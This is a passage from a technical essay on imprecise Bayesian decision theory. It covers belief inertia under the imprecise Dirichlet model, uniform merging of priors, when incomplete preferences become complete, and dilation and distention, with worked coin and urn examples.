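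(k + st)/(N + s),

which is an average of t and the observed frequency k/N, with weights s and N. A prior with s = 2 therefore counts for as much as two tosses, and a prior with s = 6,000 for as much as 6,000.

Fixing s and letting t take every value between 0 and 1 gives a set of priors called the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley introduced in 1996. It is named after the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta to more than two outcomes. Before any toss, the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1. After N tosses, it lies between k/(N + s) and (k + s)/(N + s). The width of this interval is s/(N + s), which goes to zero as N grows, whatever the sequence of heads and tails.

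If s can also take any positive value, the set contains every Beta prior, and the interval never narrows. After k heads in N tosses, a prior with t = x + (Nx − k)/s gives heads on the next toss a probability of x, and this t lies between 0 and 1 once s is large enough. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the prior with s = 6,000 and t = 0.09 gives heads a probability of 610/6,100, or 0.1. The table compares the two sets for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time.

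| Tosses | Heads | Next toss, s = 2 | Diameter, s = 2 | Next toss, any s | Diameter, any s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.48 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.17 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.6999 to 0.7001 | 0.017 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The diameter of the first set goes to zero more slowly than the interval for the next toss, because the diameter also covers events in the distant future. Once the record contains at least one head and one tail, the two members furthest apart are close to Beta(k, N − k + s) and Beta(k + s, N − k). The distance between their means shrinks as 1/N, but the spread of each shrinks only as 1/√N, so they come to overlap almost entirely. This set merges uniformly even though no finite list of similar priors could generate it. When t is close to 0, the prior puts nearly all its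 weight on biases near 0, and a mixture of finitely many such priors can do this only up to a limit.

Every pair of priors in the second set still merges, because all Beta priors are mutually absolutely continuous. Even under the prior with s = 6,000 and t = 0.09, the predicted probability of heads eventually approaches the observed frequency, and after 700,000 heads in a million tosses it is 0.696. Under another prior in the set, with s in the tens of millions, it is 0.1 after the same tosses. Because the set contains priors with arbitrarily large s, some predictions will have hardly changed after any given number of tosses.

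An agent can begin with no opinion at all about the next toss and still learn, as the first set shows. Having no upper limit on s prevents learning. If the agent admits every value of s up to some maximum S, the interval after N tosses is the same as for s = S alone, and it shrinks to zero as N grows.

### Belief inertia

Philosophers discuss the second set under the name "belief inertia". It troubles them because a popular argument for using sets of priors seems to lead to it. The philosopher James Joyce argued that assigning a single probability often goes beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose you know only that an urn holds 100 marbles. Treating "black" and "not black" alike gives a probability of 1/2 for drawing a black marble, while treating the eleven basic English colour words alike gives 1/11. Joyce's answer is to admit every probability function compatible with the evidence.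 For a coin you know nothing about, this includes very stubborn priors, since no evidence counts against them.

Joyce accepts the result. He thinks learning from data requires prior views about how the data should change your beliefs, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no definite views of that kind. This is plausible for an isolated case, since few people face a coin they know nothing about.

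Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that on Joyce's view such failures of learning affect nearly every belief. Walley had already discussed failures of this kind in his 1991 monograph on imprecise probability. Vallinder considers what the set must contain before any evidence comes in. Some constraints seem reasonable even then. For example, an agent who learns that an event's chance is 0.3 should give it a probability of 0.3. But this constrains only conditional probabilities. It doesn't determine how probable it is that the chance is 0.3, so the probability of any contingent proposition can still be anything between 0 and 1.

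The agent could narrow that range by learning the chance of the event, inferring it from physical symmetries, or deferring to an expert, but Vallinder finds that each method needs a belief that is itself maximally imprecise. To infer the chance of heads from a coin's shape, for instance, the agent must already think it likely that the time of day makes no difference. He concludes that a proposition keeps the full range from 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically entails that it is true or false. The agent can still make some comparisons, since every prior makes four heads in a row more probable than five, but not many others. Susanna Rinard had examined how maximal imprecision affects such comparisons in 2013.

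Stubborn priors are a smaller problem for agents with a single prior. If an agent starts with any one Beta prior, its estimate will eventually approach the coin's true chance of heads, however slowly. And a permissive theory allows an agent to adopt a stubborn prior, whereas Joyce's theory requires the agent to include all of them.

Xu (2025) also argues, in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, that if inertia is possible, an agent's final state may depend on whether it became aware of new possibilities before or after it received the evidence. Xu finds this order-dependence hard to accept.

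### Restricting the initial set

The obvious reply is to exclude the priors that change least in response to evidence. Joyce mentions two restrictions that might do this, without endorsing them. Each prior would have to give some weight to every range of biases, and its initial probability of heads would have to lie within fixed limits, such as 0.2 and 0.8.

Vallinder proves that these restrictions fail, because whatever the record, every value between the two limits is still the prediction of some admissible prior. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The prior Beta(2800, 7200) meets both conditions, since it starts at 0.28 and gives weight to every range of biases. After these tosses, its prediction is 3,300/11,000, or 0.3. The restrictions stop the agent's probabilities from ranging from 0 to 1, but more evidence still doesn't narrow the range that remains.

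Vallinder then suggests admitting only Beta(α, β) priors with β/m ≤ α ≤ mβ for some number m, and incorrectly states that this makes learning possible. The condition limits only the ratio of α to β, which fixes the initial probability of heads. With m = 4, it only requires that probability to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Since α + β can still be arbitrarily large, Vallinder's theorem applies, and the initial range does not narrow.

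An upper limit s on α + β works, but the agent has to choose s. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, s = 2 gives an interval from 0.58 to 0.75, and s = 200 gives one from 0.03 to 0.99. Someone with no evidence about the coin has no evidence for either value of s. Choosing a limit therefore looks like the kind of leap Joyce objected to when others chose a single prior. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma, in which the escapes from inertia seem to conflict with the principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence.

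How serious this is depends on why the agent has a set of priors. In Bewley's theory, the set represents the agent's preferences and need not contain every prior that the evidence allows, so the agent can have a limited s without contradicting itself. Vallinder allows a similar response, that how far to go beyond the evidence is partly a matter of taste. But then a defender of sets can no longer accuse someone who uses a single prior of going beyond the evidence, only of going further than necessary.

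Clinton Castro and Casey Hart (2019) made a related argument against philosophers who hold that a body of evidence permits only one attitude. When several precise probabilities look reasonable, these philosophers might reply that the evidence requires the one broad attitude that includes them all. Castro and Hart argue that this reply leads to an indefensible theory of knowledge. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends imprecise probabilities against such criticism and argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of them. The imprecise Dirichlet model shows that imprecision alone doesn't cause inertia, but it leaves open why evidence should require one value of s.

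### Discarding priors that fit badly

Another reply is that the agent could start with the same large set of priors but, instead of updating every one, drop any that gave the evidence too low a probability.

The simplest rule has a fixed threshold, and Vallinder notes two faults in it. The set of priors may become empty, and the order of the evidence can matter. The set is bound to become empty if the agent applies the rule to the record as a whole, because any particular long sequence of tosses is very improbable under every reasonable prior. Order can matter if the agent applies the rule toss by toss. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the agent keeps the prior Beta(0.25, 0.75) if heads comes first and tails second, because the prior gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.375. The agent drops the same prior if tails comes first and heads second, because the probabilities are then 0.75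 and 0.125.

A relative threshold avoids these faults if the agent applies it to the whole record. Suppose the agent keeps a prior only if the record is at least one hundredth as probable under it as under the best-fitting priors in the set. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the record is more than 10^46 times less probable under the prior with s = 6,000 and t = 0.09 than under the best-fitting priors, so the agent drops that prior. If the set contains all Beta priors, the surviving predictions range from about 0.55 to 0.82 after those 100 tosses, and from about 0.66 to 0.74 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. The agent now learns despite starting from complete ignorance and placing no limit on s.

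But the agent still has to choose the fraction, and it has no more evidence for one hundredth than for one thousandth. Discarding priors also breaks the connection that Bewley's axioms make between preferences before and after the evidence. Suppose that before observing E, an agent has no preference for f over g when both acts are modified to yield nothing outside E, because one of its priors doesn't favor f. If it discards that prior after observing E, it may come to prefer f to g. The agent therefore can't tell what it will prefer after E by conditioning its present set of priors.

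### Constraining the set as a whole

Every Beta prior approaches the observed frequency in the long run. Requiring each prior to be able to learn therefore excludes none of them, even though the set they form can't learn. Sarah Moss proposed in 2021 that some requirements of rationality apply to the whole set rather than to its individual members. For coins, this might mean that the set's interval for the next toss must narrow as more tosses are observed. Any set with a limit on s meets this requirement, but the set of all Beta priors does not.

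This applies the requirement to the whole set, which is where the failure occurs, but it doesn't determine which set the agent should have, since any finite limit on s satisfies it. It also gives up the idea that we can judge each prior on its own. The prior with s = 6,000 and t = 0.09 is acceptable in a set where s goes no higher than 10,000, but it also belongs to the unacceptable set, where s has no limit. If compatibility with the evidence is a property of single priors, as it is for Joyce, the agent has to leave out some priors that have nothing wrong with them individually.

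Vallinder thinks adding structure to the set is more promising. The agent could weight each prior by how well the evidence supports it, or could hold some judgements with more confidence than others. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it might be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. But the range of probabilities stays as wide as before. The unanimity rule doesn't use weights, so this approach could change the agent's preferences only under a different decision rule.

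### Uncertain evidence and other preferences

Uniform merging doesn't require the agent to become certain of what it observes. Stewart and Nielsen prove a version of Corollary 1 for Jeffrey conditioning. The set must satisfy the same conditions as before, and each pair in it must satisfy the conditions of Huttegger's theorem.

The earlier proof does not carry over directly, because Jeffrey conditioning can turn a convex set into one that isn't convex. Their example has four states and a set made up of two priors, P = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and Q = (1/8, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8), and all their mixtures. The evidence raises the probability that the state is one of the first two to 2/3. P becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6), and Q becomes (2/15, 8/15, 2/9, 1/9). Mixing these updated priors with weights 4/9 and 5/9 gives the first state probability 0.222 and the third 0.198. The only prior in the original set that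 gives the third state 0.198 after the update also gives the first state 0.198, so updating the original set does not produce this mixture.

A distribution updated by Jeffrey conditioning is an average of ordinary conditional distributions, one for each possible observation, weighted by the new probabilities of those observations. Huttegger's conditions make these weights the same for every prior. The distance between two updated priors is therefore at most the average distance between their conditional distributions, and the extreme points limit this average as before.

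Jeffrey conditioning may leave the agent less certain than ordinary conditioning would. After unlimited ordinary evidence, each event that the evidence settles has a probability of 0 or 1. With uncertain evidence, an agent whose probabilities for an event started between 0.1 and 0.9 may end with all of them at 0.8, so the agent no longer faces ambiguity about the event but still faces risk.

Bier and Engelage (2010), in *Merging of Opinions under Uncertainty*, extend the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to a different class of preferences. Variational preferences, which correspond to convex risk measures in finance, generalise maxmin. The agent values an act f at

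min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) },

where the penalty c(P) is high for distributions that the agent takes less seriously. If the penalty is zero for every distribution in a set and infinite for all others, this is maxmin. Bier and Engelage conclude that in the limit, agents with such preferences behave like expected utility maximisers who know the true distribution, whatever their initial view of the risks. *Merging of opinions under uncertainty* extends this to agents whose evaluations at different dates are not consistent with one another. Engelage, in *On Dynamic Coherent and Convex Risk Measures*, explains that the proof takes the formula with its penalties as given at each date, because constructing the later penalties from the earlier ones leads to problems of consistency over time.

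The result can't hold for every penalty. A maxmin agent whose set contains all Beta priors values a bet on heads at its worst case, which stays at zero after any number of tosses. So these preferences need some limit on stubborn priors too. They are also complete from the start, so evidence reduces the effect of ambiguity on how the agent values acts but has no missing rankings to fill in.

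## Does merging make preferences complete?

Uniform merging brings the agent's probabilities together, but the unanimity rule compares acts by their expected utilities. We therefore need to know how much an act's expected utility can differ when calculated with probabilities that are close to each other.

### From probabilities to expected utilities

Take two acts f and g, and let h = u(f) − u(g) be the difference in utility between them in each state. The agent prefers f if the expectation of h is positive under every distribution in the set, and prefers g if it is negative under every distribution. Let R be the range of h, which is its highest value minus its lowest. For any two distributions P and Q,

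|E_P[h] − E_Q[h]| ≤ R · d(P, Q),

where d is the total variation distance.

To see why, add a constant to h so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is R. This changes both expectations by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If h equals R on some event A and 0 elsewhere, its expectation under P is R · P(A), and the gap is R times the difference between P(A) and Q(A), which is at most R · d(P, Q). Any other h is a stack of thin bets of this kind:

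E_P[h] = ∫ P(h > t) dt, with t running from 0 to R.

For each t, "h is greater than t" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most d(P, Q). Integrating these differences over a range of length R gives the bound.

The bound can't be improved. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, note that the total variation distance is half the largest gap in expectation that any function with values between −1 and 1 can have. Such a function has a range of at most 2, so a function with the largest gap reaches the bound exactly. The bent coin reaches it too. Ticket H is worth $50 more than ticket L if the coin lands heads and $50 less if it lands tails, so R is $100. The admissible chances of heads run from 0.4 to 0.6, a spread of 0.2. The expected difference between the tickets runs from −$10 to $10, a spread of $20, which equals 0.2 × $100.

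For any two distributions in a set of diameter D, the difference in expected utility is at most R · D. Marinacci and Massari prove the qualitative version, that when utility is bounded, the difference in expected utility goes to zero as the distance between two updated distributions does. The bound also gives a rate, because it shrinks in proportion to D.

If both acts depend only on the next toss, so does every event in the derivation, and only the probabilities for that toss matter. In the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, after 70 heads in 100 tosses, the diameter over the whole future is 0.17, but the interval for the next toss is only 0.02 wide. With $100 at stake, the priors can differ by $17 on the value of an act that depends on the distant future, but by only $2 on the value of a bet on the next toss. For such bets, weak merging of the whole set by a common date is enough. Marinacci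 and Massari consider only acts of this kind, and say that ambiguity fades away when the largest distance between two priors' forecasts of the next observation goes to zero.

### When the agent can rank a pair

Suppose that after n observations, some prior in the set gives h an expectation of at least ε, and R · D_n is less than ε. Then every prior in the set gives h a positive expectation, so the agent prefers f to g. If the set merges uniformly, R · D_n eventually falls below any positive ε. So if the expected difference between f and g stays at least ε away from zero, the agent ranks them from some date on.

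When a bet on heads is offered anew before each toss, the difference in expected utility between the bet and a lottery with the same prize depends on where the frequency of heads settles. If it settles at 0.7 and the lottery's winning chance is r, the difference tends to 0.7 − r, as a share of the prize's utility. The agent eventually ranks the bet against every such lottery except the one with a winning chance of exactly 0.7.

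Other acts depend on the whole sequence, such as a ticket that pays $100 if the long-run frequency of heads is above 0.65. By Lévy's theorem, under each prior the expectation of such an act h converges with probability 1 to the value h takes on the actual sequence. The ticket will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, so the agent is certain that it will eventually rank the ticket against a lottery with a 0.5 chance of $100, or any other chance strictly between 0 and 1. It may fail to rank two acts of this kind for ever only if their consequences turn out to be equally good.

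These results hold if each pair of priors merges and the set of priors is finite, but pairwise merging is not enough in general. For example, if the set contains all Beta priors, the interval of probabilities for heads on the next toss never narrows, so the agent never ranks a bet on heads against any lottery whose chance of winning is strictly between 0 and 1.

### Three meanings of "complete"

The claim that merging makes preferences complete could mean any of the following:

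- **Eventual ranking.** For each pair of acts whose expected difference stays away from zero, there is a date from which the agent ranks that pair.
- **Approximate completeness.** For every ε above zero, there is a single date from which the agent ranks all pairs that are further than ε from a tie.
- **Exact completeness.** At some finite date, the agent ranks every pair of acts or is indifferent between them.

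Approximate completeness needs a common scale, because multiplying all utilities by ten moves every pair ten times further from a tie without changing any preference. Let the margin of a pair be its largest absolute expected difference under any prior in the set, divided by R. The agent ranks every pair whose margin exceeds D_n, so uniform merging guarantees approximate completeness as well as eventual ranking.

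The diameter D_n is also the smallest number for which this is true. Some two distributions in the set give an event A probabilities that differ by nearly D_n. The agent can't rank a bet on A against a lottery whose chance of winning is just above the lower probability, although the distribution with the higher probability gives the bet an advantage of nearly D_n. So for every ε, preferences are approximately complete from some date on exactly when the set merges uniformly.

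Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure incompleteness directly from preferences. For an event E, they find the range of winning chances for which an agent can't rank a lottery against a bet on E with the same prizes. They prove that the width of this range equals the highest probability of E in the agent's set of probabilities minus the lowest. The diameter of the set is the largest such width over all events.

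Uniform merging does not guarantee exact completeness. As long as two updated distributions differ on any event, some lottery remains incomparable to a bet on that event, and updating often preserves some difference forever. In Marinacci and Massari's urn, the two priors start with odds of 1 to 1 and 3 to 1 that the urn holds two white balls. Each white draw doubles both odds, and each red draw halves them, so the second odds are always three times the first. After seven white draws in ten, the odds are 16 to 1 and 48 to 1. After 67 white draws in 100, the two probabilities still differ, but by less than one part in ten billion.

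Preferences do become exactly complete if the evidence rules out everything the priors disagree about. If the urn could hold either two white balls or three, a single red draw would exclude three. Both priors would then update to probability 1 on two white balls, so the set would contain a single distribution. No finite record of tosses can do this for Beta priors, because no such record excludes any bias strictly between 0 and 1.

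### Near-ties

The pairs that remain incomparable are near-ties, and new ones can arise at every date. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that the model's interval for the next observation always contains the observed frequency. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the agent can't rank a bet on heads against a lottery with a 0.70 chance of winning. If the next toss lands heads, it can't rank the bet against a lottery with a 71/101 chance, or about 0.703. Once the agent has seen at least one head and one tail, there is always some lottery it can't rank against the bet, though the lottery may change from toss to toss.

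A particular pair can also switch between comparable and incomparable forever. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.7 and the agent compares the bet with a 0.7 lottery at every date. With s = 2, it has no ranking if the number of heads is in a window about two heads wide around 70 percent of the tosses. The chance of this is about 17 percent after 100 tosses and 1.7 percent after 10,000. But with probability 1, the number of heads returns to the window infinitely often. Between returns, the agent sometimes prefers the bet and sometimes the lottery.

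When two acts are nearly tied, choosing arbitrarily between them leads to little expected loss. If the agent can't rank them, the expected loss from taking either one is at most R · D_n under every prior in the set. For a $100 bet on the next toss, using the diameter for that toss alone, this bound is at most $1.96 after 100 tosses and about 2 cents after 10,000.

Near-ties need not be rare, however, because other people may set their prices using the same evidence. Suppose a seller offers the $100 ticket on heads before each toss, at a price in dollars equal to the percentage of heads so far. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the price is $70, while the ticket is worth between $68.63 and $70.59 to the agent, if utility is proportional to money. An agent that follows Bewley's inertia assumption never buys at the seller's price, however many tosses it sees, because the price always lies inside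 the interval. A discount of $1.38 would be enough after 100 tosses, and the discount it needs shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue.

### How much evidence a ranking needs

In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the agent prefers a bet on heads to a lottery with chance r once the lowest probability of heads, k/(N + s), exceeds r. If the observed frequency after N tosses is x, so that k = xN, this requires

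N > s · r / (x − r).

If the lottery's chance r is above x, the agent prefers the lottery once the highest probability, (k + s)/(N + s), falls below r, which requires N > s(1 − r)/(r − x). When 70 percent of the tosses are heads, the agent can rank the two options once the number of tosses exceeds the figure in the table.

| Chance in the lottery | Eventual preference | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
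| 0.65 | bet on heads | 13 | 26 | 2,600 |
| 0.69 | bet on heads | 69 | 138 | 13,800 |
| 0.699 | bet on heads | 699 | 1,398 | 139,800 |
| 0.71 | lottery | 29 | 58 | 5,800 |
| 0.75 | lottery | 5 | 10 | 1,000 |

A record can contain exactly 70 percent heads only when the number of tosses is a multiple of ten. With s = 2, the bet therefore first beats the 0.65 lottery after 21 heads in 30 tosses, and the 0.69 lottery after 98 heads in 140.

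The number of tosses needed is proportional to s, which Bernard describes as the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision. He suggests a value of 1 or 2. The number of tosses is also roughly inversely proportional to the gap between r and the observed frequency, so a lottery ten times closer to a tie takes about ten times as many. Acts that depend on the distant future can take longer. The diameter over all events shrinks only as 1/√N, so a margin ten times smaller may need a hundred times as many tosses.

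These figures assume that the frequency of heads stays at 70 percent, but a real coin's frequency fluctuates. After 140 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.7, the standard deviation of the frequency is nearly 0.04, about four times the gap between 0.69 and 0.70. With s = 2, the agent then has about a 54 percent chance of preferring the bet to the 0.69 lottery, a 14 percent chance of having no ranking, and a 32 percent chance of preferring the lottery, which is the worse option. The chance that it prefers the bet reaches 95 percent after about 6,000 tosses for the 0.69 lottery and about 280 for the 0.65 lottery.

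The range of the agent's probabilities shrinks as 1/N, but sampling error only as 1/√N. An agent with a small s will therefore usually rank the options well before it has enough evidence for the ranking to be reliable. A larger s keeps the agent undecided for longer. With s = 200, it needs 13,800 tosses with 70 percent heads to prefer the bet to the 0.69 lottery, and by then sampling error is unlikely to reverse the order.

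### Utility without limits

The bound is useful only if R is finite. If utility has no upper limit, two distributions can become arbitrarily close while the expected utilities they give to an available act still differ by a fixed amount. In an example from Dudley that Gibbs and Su report, one distribution gives probability 1/n to the number n and the rest to 0, and the other gives probability 1 to 0. The total variation distance between them is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but their means differ by 1 for every n.

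The same can happen to an agent that learns by Bayes' rule. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent has two priors. The first gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it 3/4. The coin lands heads every time. After ten tosses, the probability that the coin is fair is about 0.001 under the first prior and 0.003 under the second, and the gap roughly halves with each further head. Suppose that after n heads someone offers the agent a ticket that yields a utility of 2^n if the next toss lands tails. As n grows, the ticket's expected utility approaches 0.5 under the first prior and 1.5 under the second. From the third head onwards, the agent can't rank the ticket against a certain utility of 1.

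This doesn't contradict the bound, because the range R grows as fast as the distance shrinks. These pairs approach a tie relative to the stakes, but the expected utility in dispute stays the same size. So a near-tie leaves little expected utility in dispute only if the stakes are bounded.

Unbounded utility is less of a problem when the agent compares the same two acts throughout. Lévy's theorem requires only that h, the difference in their utility, have a finite expectation. If a finite set of mutually absolutely continuous priors all give h a finite expectation, they all assign probability one to their expectations of h converging to its actual value. The agent will then eventually rank the two acts unless their consequences turn out to be equally good. Problems remain for acts whose stakes rise over time and for acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined.

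### Indecision about tastes

Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to add 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, and the other 15 years at 90 percent. The patient may be unable to rank the treatments even if they know exactly what each one does. This incompleteness comes from the patient's tastes, and modeling it requires several utility functions instead of one.

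Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for agents who are undecided about both beliefs and tastes. In the version that Karni and Vierø use, there is a set C of distributions and a separate set U of utility functions:

f is preferred to g if and only if E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C and every u in U.

Bewley's theory is the special case in which U contains a single function. Conditioning on evidence changes the distributions in C but leaves U unchanged.

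Suppose the agent hesitates between two attitudes to risk. Under one, the utility of x dollars is x, and under the other it is √x. A ticket that pays $100 with a known chance p is worth a guaranteed $100p under the first and $100p² under the second. For an even chance, these amounts are $50 and $25. The agent can't rank the ticket against any guaranteed amount between them, although it knows all the probabilities. The next table shows the results for the agent with s = 2 when it has these two attitudes and the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time.

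| Tosses | Probability of heads | Certain sums not ranked against the ticket | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | $0 to $100 | $100 |
| 10 | 0.583 to 0.750 | $34.03 to $75.00 | $40.97 |
| 100 | 0.686 to 0.706 | $47.10 to $70.59 | $23.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.6999 to 0.7001 | $48.98 to $70.01 | $21.03 |

The width falls quickly at first because the probabilities converge, but it can't fall below $21, the gap between $49 and $70. The agent can still learn to rank a bet on heads against a lottery with the same two prizes. In that comparison, both utility functions give a higher expected utility to whichever option is more likely to pay the larger prize, so only the probabilities matter. This is why Karni and Vierø's measure of incomplete beliefs doesn't depend on the agent's tastes.

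Evidence can affect the remaining range by changing the risk. For an even chance of heads, the width would be $25. If the coin turned out to land heads 90 percent of the time, the width would tend to $9, and if it always landed heads, both functions would value the ticket at $100. The patient's choice is different if both outcomes are certain, because there is then no risk for evidence to remove. Evidence might still help if the patient's hesitation is partly about a fact, such as how it feels to live with the side effects, because reports from other patients could provide evidence about that.

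*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) distinguishes models with several probability distributions and one utility function, models with one distribution and several utility functions, and models with several of both. In the last kind, the two sets are either separate or combined into particular pairs. Pairs suit a committee whose members each have their own beliefs and values. If their probabilities merge uniformly, the members come to agree about what will happen and disagree only about which outcomes are better. In the limit, every model with several utility functions reduces to one distribution combined with those functions.

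Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, axiomatise the model with one distribution and several utilities. They also show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterises agents who are undecided only in their beliefs or only in their tastes. Uniform merging gives approximate completeness for agents undecided only in their beliefs. Agents undecided only in their tastes have only one prior, so merging has no disagreement between priors to remove.

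It can be hard to tell from preferences which kind of indecision an agent has. Nau warns that an agent may value the same consequence more in some states than in others, and that this has exactly the same effect on preferences as a difference in belief. Suppose someone knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.5, but can't decide whether money is worth the same on a rainy day as on a dry one, or up to one and a half times as much. They can't rank a bet on rain against a lottery that is independent of the weather and pays the same prize with a chance between 0.5 and 0.6. An observer who assumed that money has the same value in all weather would conclude that their probability of rain ranges from 0.5 to 0.6. More weather records would not narrow that range, because the person already knows the chance of rain.

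Experiments can still look for signs that incompleteness comes from beliefs. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choice tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit Bewley's preferences but not models that assume completeness. They report evidence of incompleteness due to multiple priors over an ambiguous event. Their results suggest that beliefs are one source of incompleteness, but don't establish how much of people's indecision comes from beliefs rather than tastes.

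## Can more evidence make incompleteness worse for a while?

Uniform merging makes an agent's preferences nearly complete in the long run, but not every observation brings them closer to completeness. In Marinacci and Massari's urn, the agent lost a ranking because its range of probabilities shifted while narrowing. A range can also widen, and the agent may know before an experiment that every possible result will widen it.

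### A coin toss that widens the range

Stewart and Nielsen describe a standard example in which an agent has two priors, which give an event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Let G be rain tomorrow in a town whose climate the agent knows little about, and call the priors the dry prior and the wet prior. Someone is also about to toss a coin that both priors treat as fair and independent of the weather. Let A be the event that the coin matches the weather, meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain.

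Before the toss, A has a probability of 0.5 under both priors. If g is the probability of rain, then

P(A) = ½g + ½(1 − g) = ½,

so g drops out. If the coin lands heads, A occurs only if it rains, and its probability becomes 0.1 under the dry prior and 0.9 under the wet one. If the coin lands tails, A occurs only if it stays dry, and the two numbers change places. Either way, the agent goes from a single probability to a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

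Suppose a ticket pays $100 if A occurs, and utility is proportional to money. Before the toss, the ticket is worth $50 under both priors, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed $40. After the toss, it is worth $10 or $90, depending on the prior, and the agent can no longer rank it against the $40.

This is an example of dilation, in which every possible result of an experiment lowers the set's lowest probability for an event and raises its highest. A single prior's probability for A can't fall after every result, or rise after every result, because its probability before the toss is an average of its probabilities afterwards. This holds for each of the two priors. The dry prior's probability moves from 0.5 to 0.1 after one result and to 0.9 after the other, and the wet prior's does the reverse.

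Dilation can occur only if heads lowers the probability of A under some priors, which lets the lowest probability fall, and raises it under others, which lets the highest rise. If A were independent of the toss under every prior, the toss would not change the range.

If an experiment has finitely many possible results, prior-by-prior updating can't guarantee the reverse of dilation, in which the new range lies strictly inside the old one whatever the result. Each prior's original probability is an average of its updated probabilities, so the old range would then have to lie strictly inside itself. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the range always narrows with each toss, but it also shifts towards the result, so the new range isn't strictly inside the old one. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls guaranteed strict narrowing "contraction", describes it as no less unsettling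 than dilation, and stresses that which one occurs depends on the updating rule. Discarding priors that fit the evidence badly would not help with the rain ticket, since both priors gave the result of the toss a probability of one half.

### When the whole set spreads out

The agent's set has a diameter of 0.8 both before and after the toss. The priors already disagreed by 0.8 about rain, and the toss only makes the probability of A depend on the probability of rain.

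Teddy Seidenfeld and others who studied dilation presented it as the opposite of merging. Stewart and Nielsen object that dilation concerns one event, while Blackwell and Dubins measured agreement by the total variation distance, which covers all events. They argue that the short-run opposite of merging should be an increase in that distance, which they call distention. An experiment distends a set of probability functions if the set's diameter, measured by that distance, grows after every possible result.

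Their example has four states and two priors, P and Q. The experiment reveals whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two.

| State | P | Q | P, if state is 1 or 2 | Q, if state is 1 or 2 | P, if state is 3 or 4 | Q, if state is 3 or 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
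| 4 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 6/7 | 3/4 |

The distance between P and Q starts at 1/10. It rises to 1/6 if the agent learns that the state is 1 or 2, and to 3/28 (about 0.107) if the agent learns that it is 3 or 4. Yet no event dilates. For instance, the probability that the state is 1 or 3 starts between 0.20 and 0.30, then moves to between 0.33 and 0.50 after the first result or between 0.14 and 0.25 after the second. Both new ranges are wider than the old one, but neither contains it.

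At first the agent can't rank a $100 ticket on that event against a sure $28. If the experiment shows that the state is 1 or 2, the ticket is worth at least $33 and the agent prefers it. If it shows that the state is 3 or 4, the ticket is worth at most $25 and the agent prefers the $28. So the agent knows that the experiment will settle this choice, even though it will also widen the range of sums that the agent can't rank against the ticket.

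Dilation and distention are therefore independent, though one experiment can produce both. In another of Stewart and Nielsen's examples, the range of probabilities for an event widens from 0.21–0.31 to either 0.03–0.33 or 0.03–0.48, depending on the result, while the diameter rises from 0.29 to 0.30 or 0.46. Distention needs at least four states, because with three, one result of any informative experiment identifies the state exactly and reduces the diameter to zero.

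The answer also depends on how distance is measured. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, falls in the four-state example, from 0.069 to 0.057 or 0.035. It can't rise after every result of an experiment, because its expected value after the experiment is never higher than its value before. But the completeness of preferences depends on the diameter, so distention makes them less complete as a whole. Dilation may leave the diameter unchanged, but it still makes preferences less complete for an agent whose only decision is whether to buy the ticket on A.

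### Late dilations are small

Neither effect contradicts the limit theorems, which imply nothing about any particular date. The dry and wet priors both give positive probability to all four combinations of coin and weather, so they are mutually absolutely continuous. Once the agent has seen the coin and the weather, both priors, after updating, give A the same probability.

Uniform merging limits how wide a late dilation can be, because no event has a range wider than the diameter at that date. Suppose an agent with the imprecise Dirichlet model and s = 2 has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses of a bent coin. The probability that the next toss matches an independent fair coin is 0.5 under every prior. If the agent sees the fair coin land first, this probability dilates, but only to a range from 0.49 to 0.51. In *Divisive conditioning*, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) show that dilation also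 occurs asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, which use a set of priors to check how far a conclusion depends on the choice of prior. A set that merges uniformly can also keep producing dilations, but their width must go to zero.

### Paying not to know

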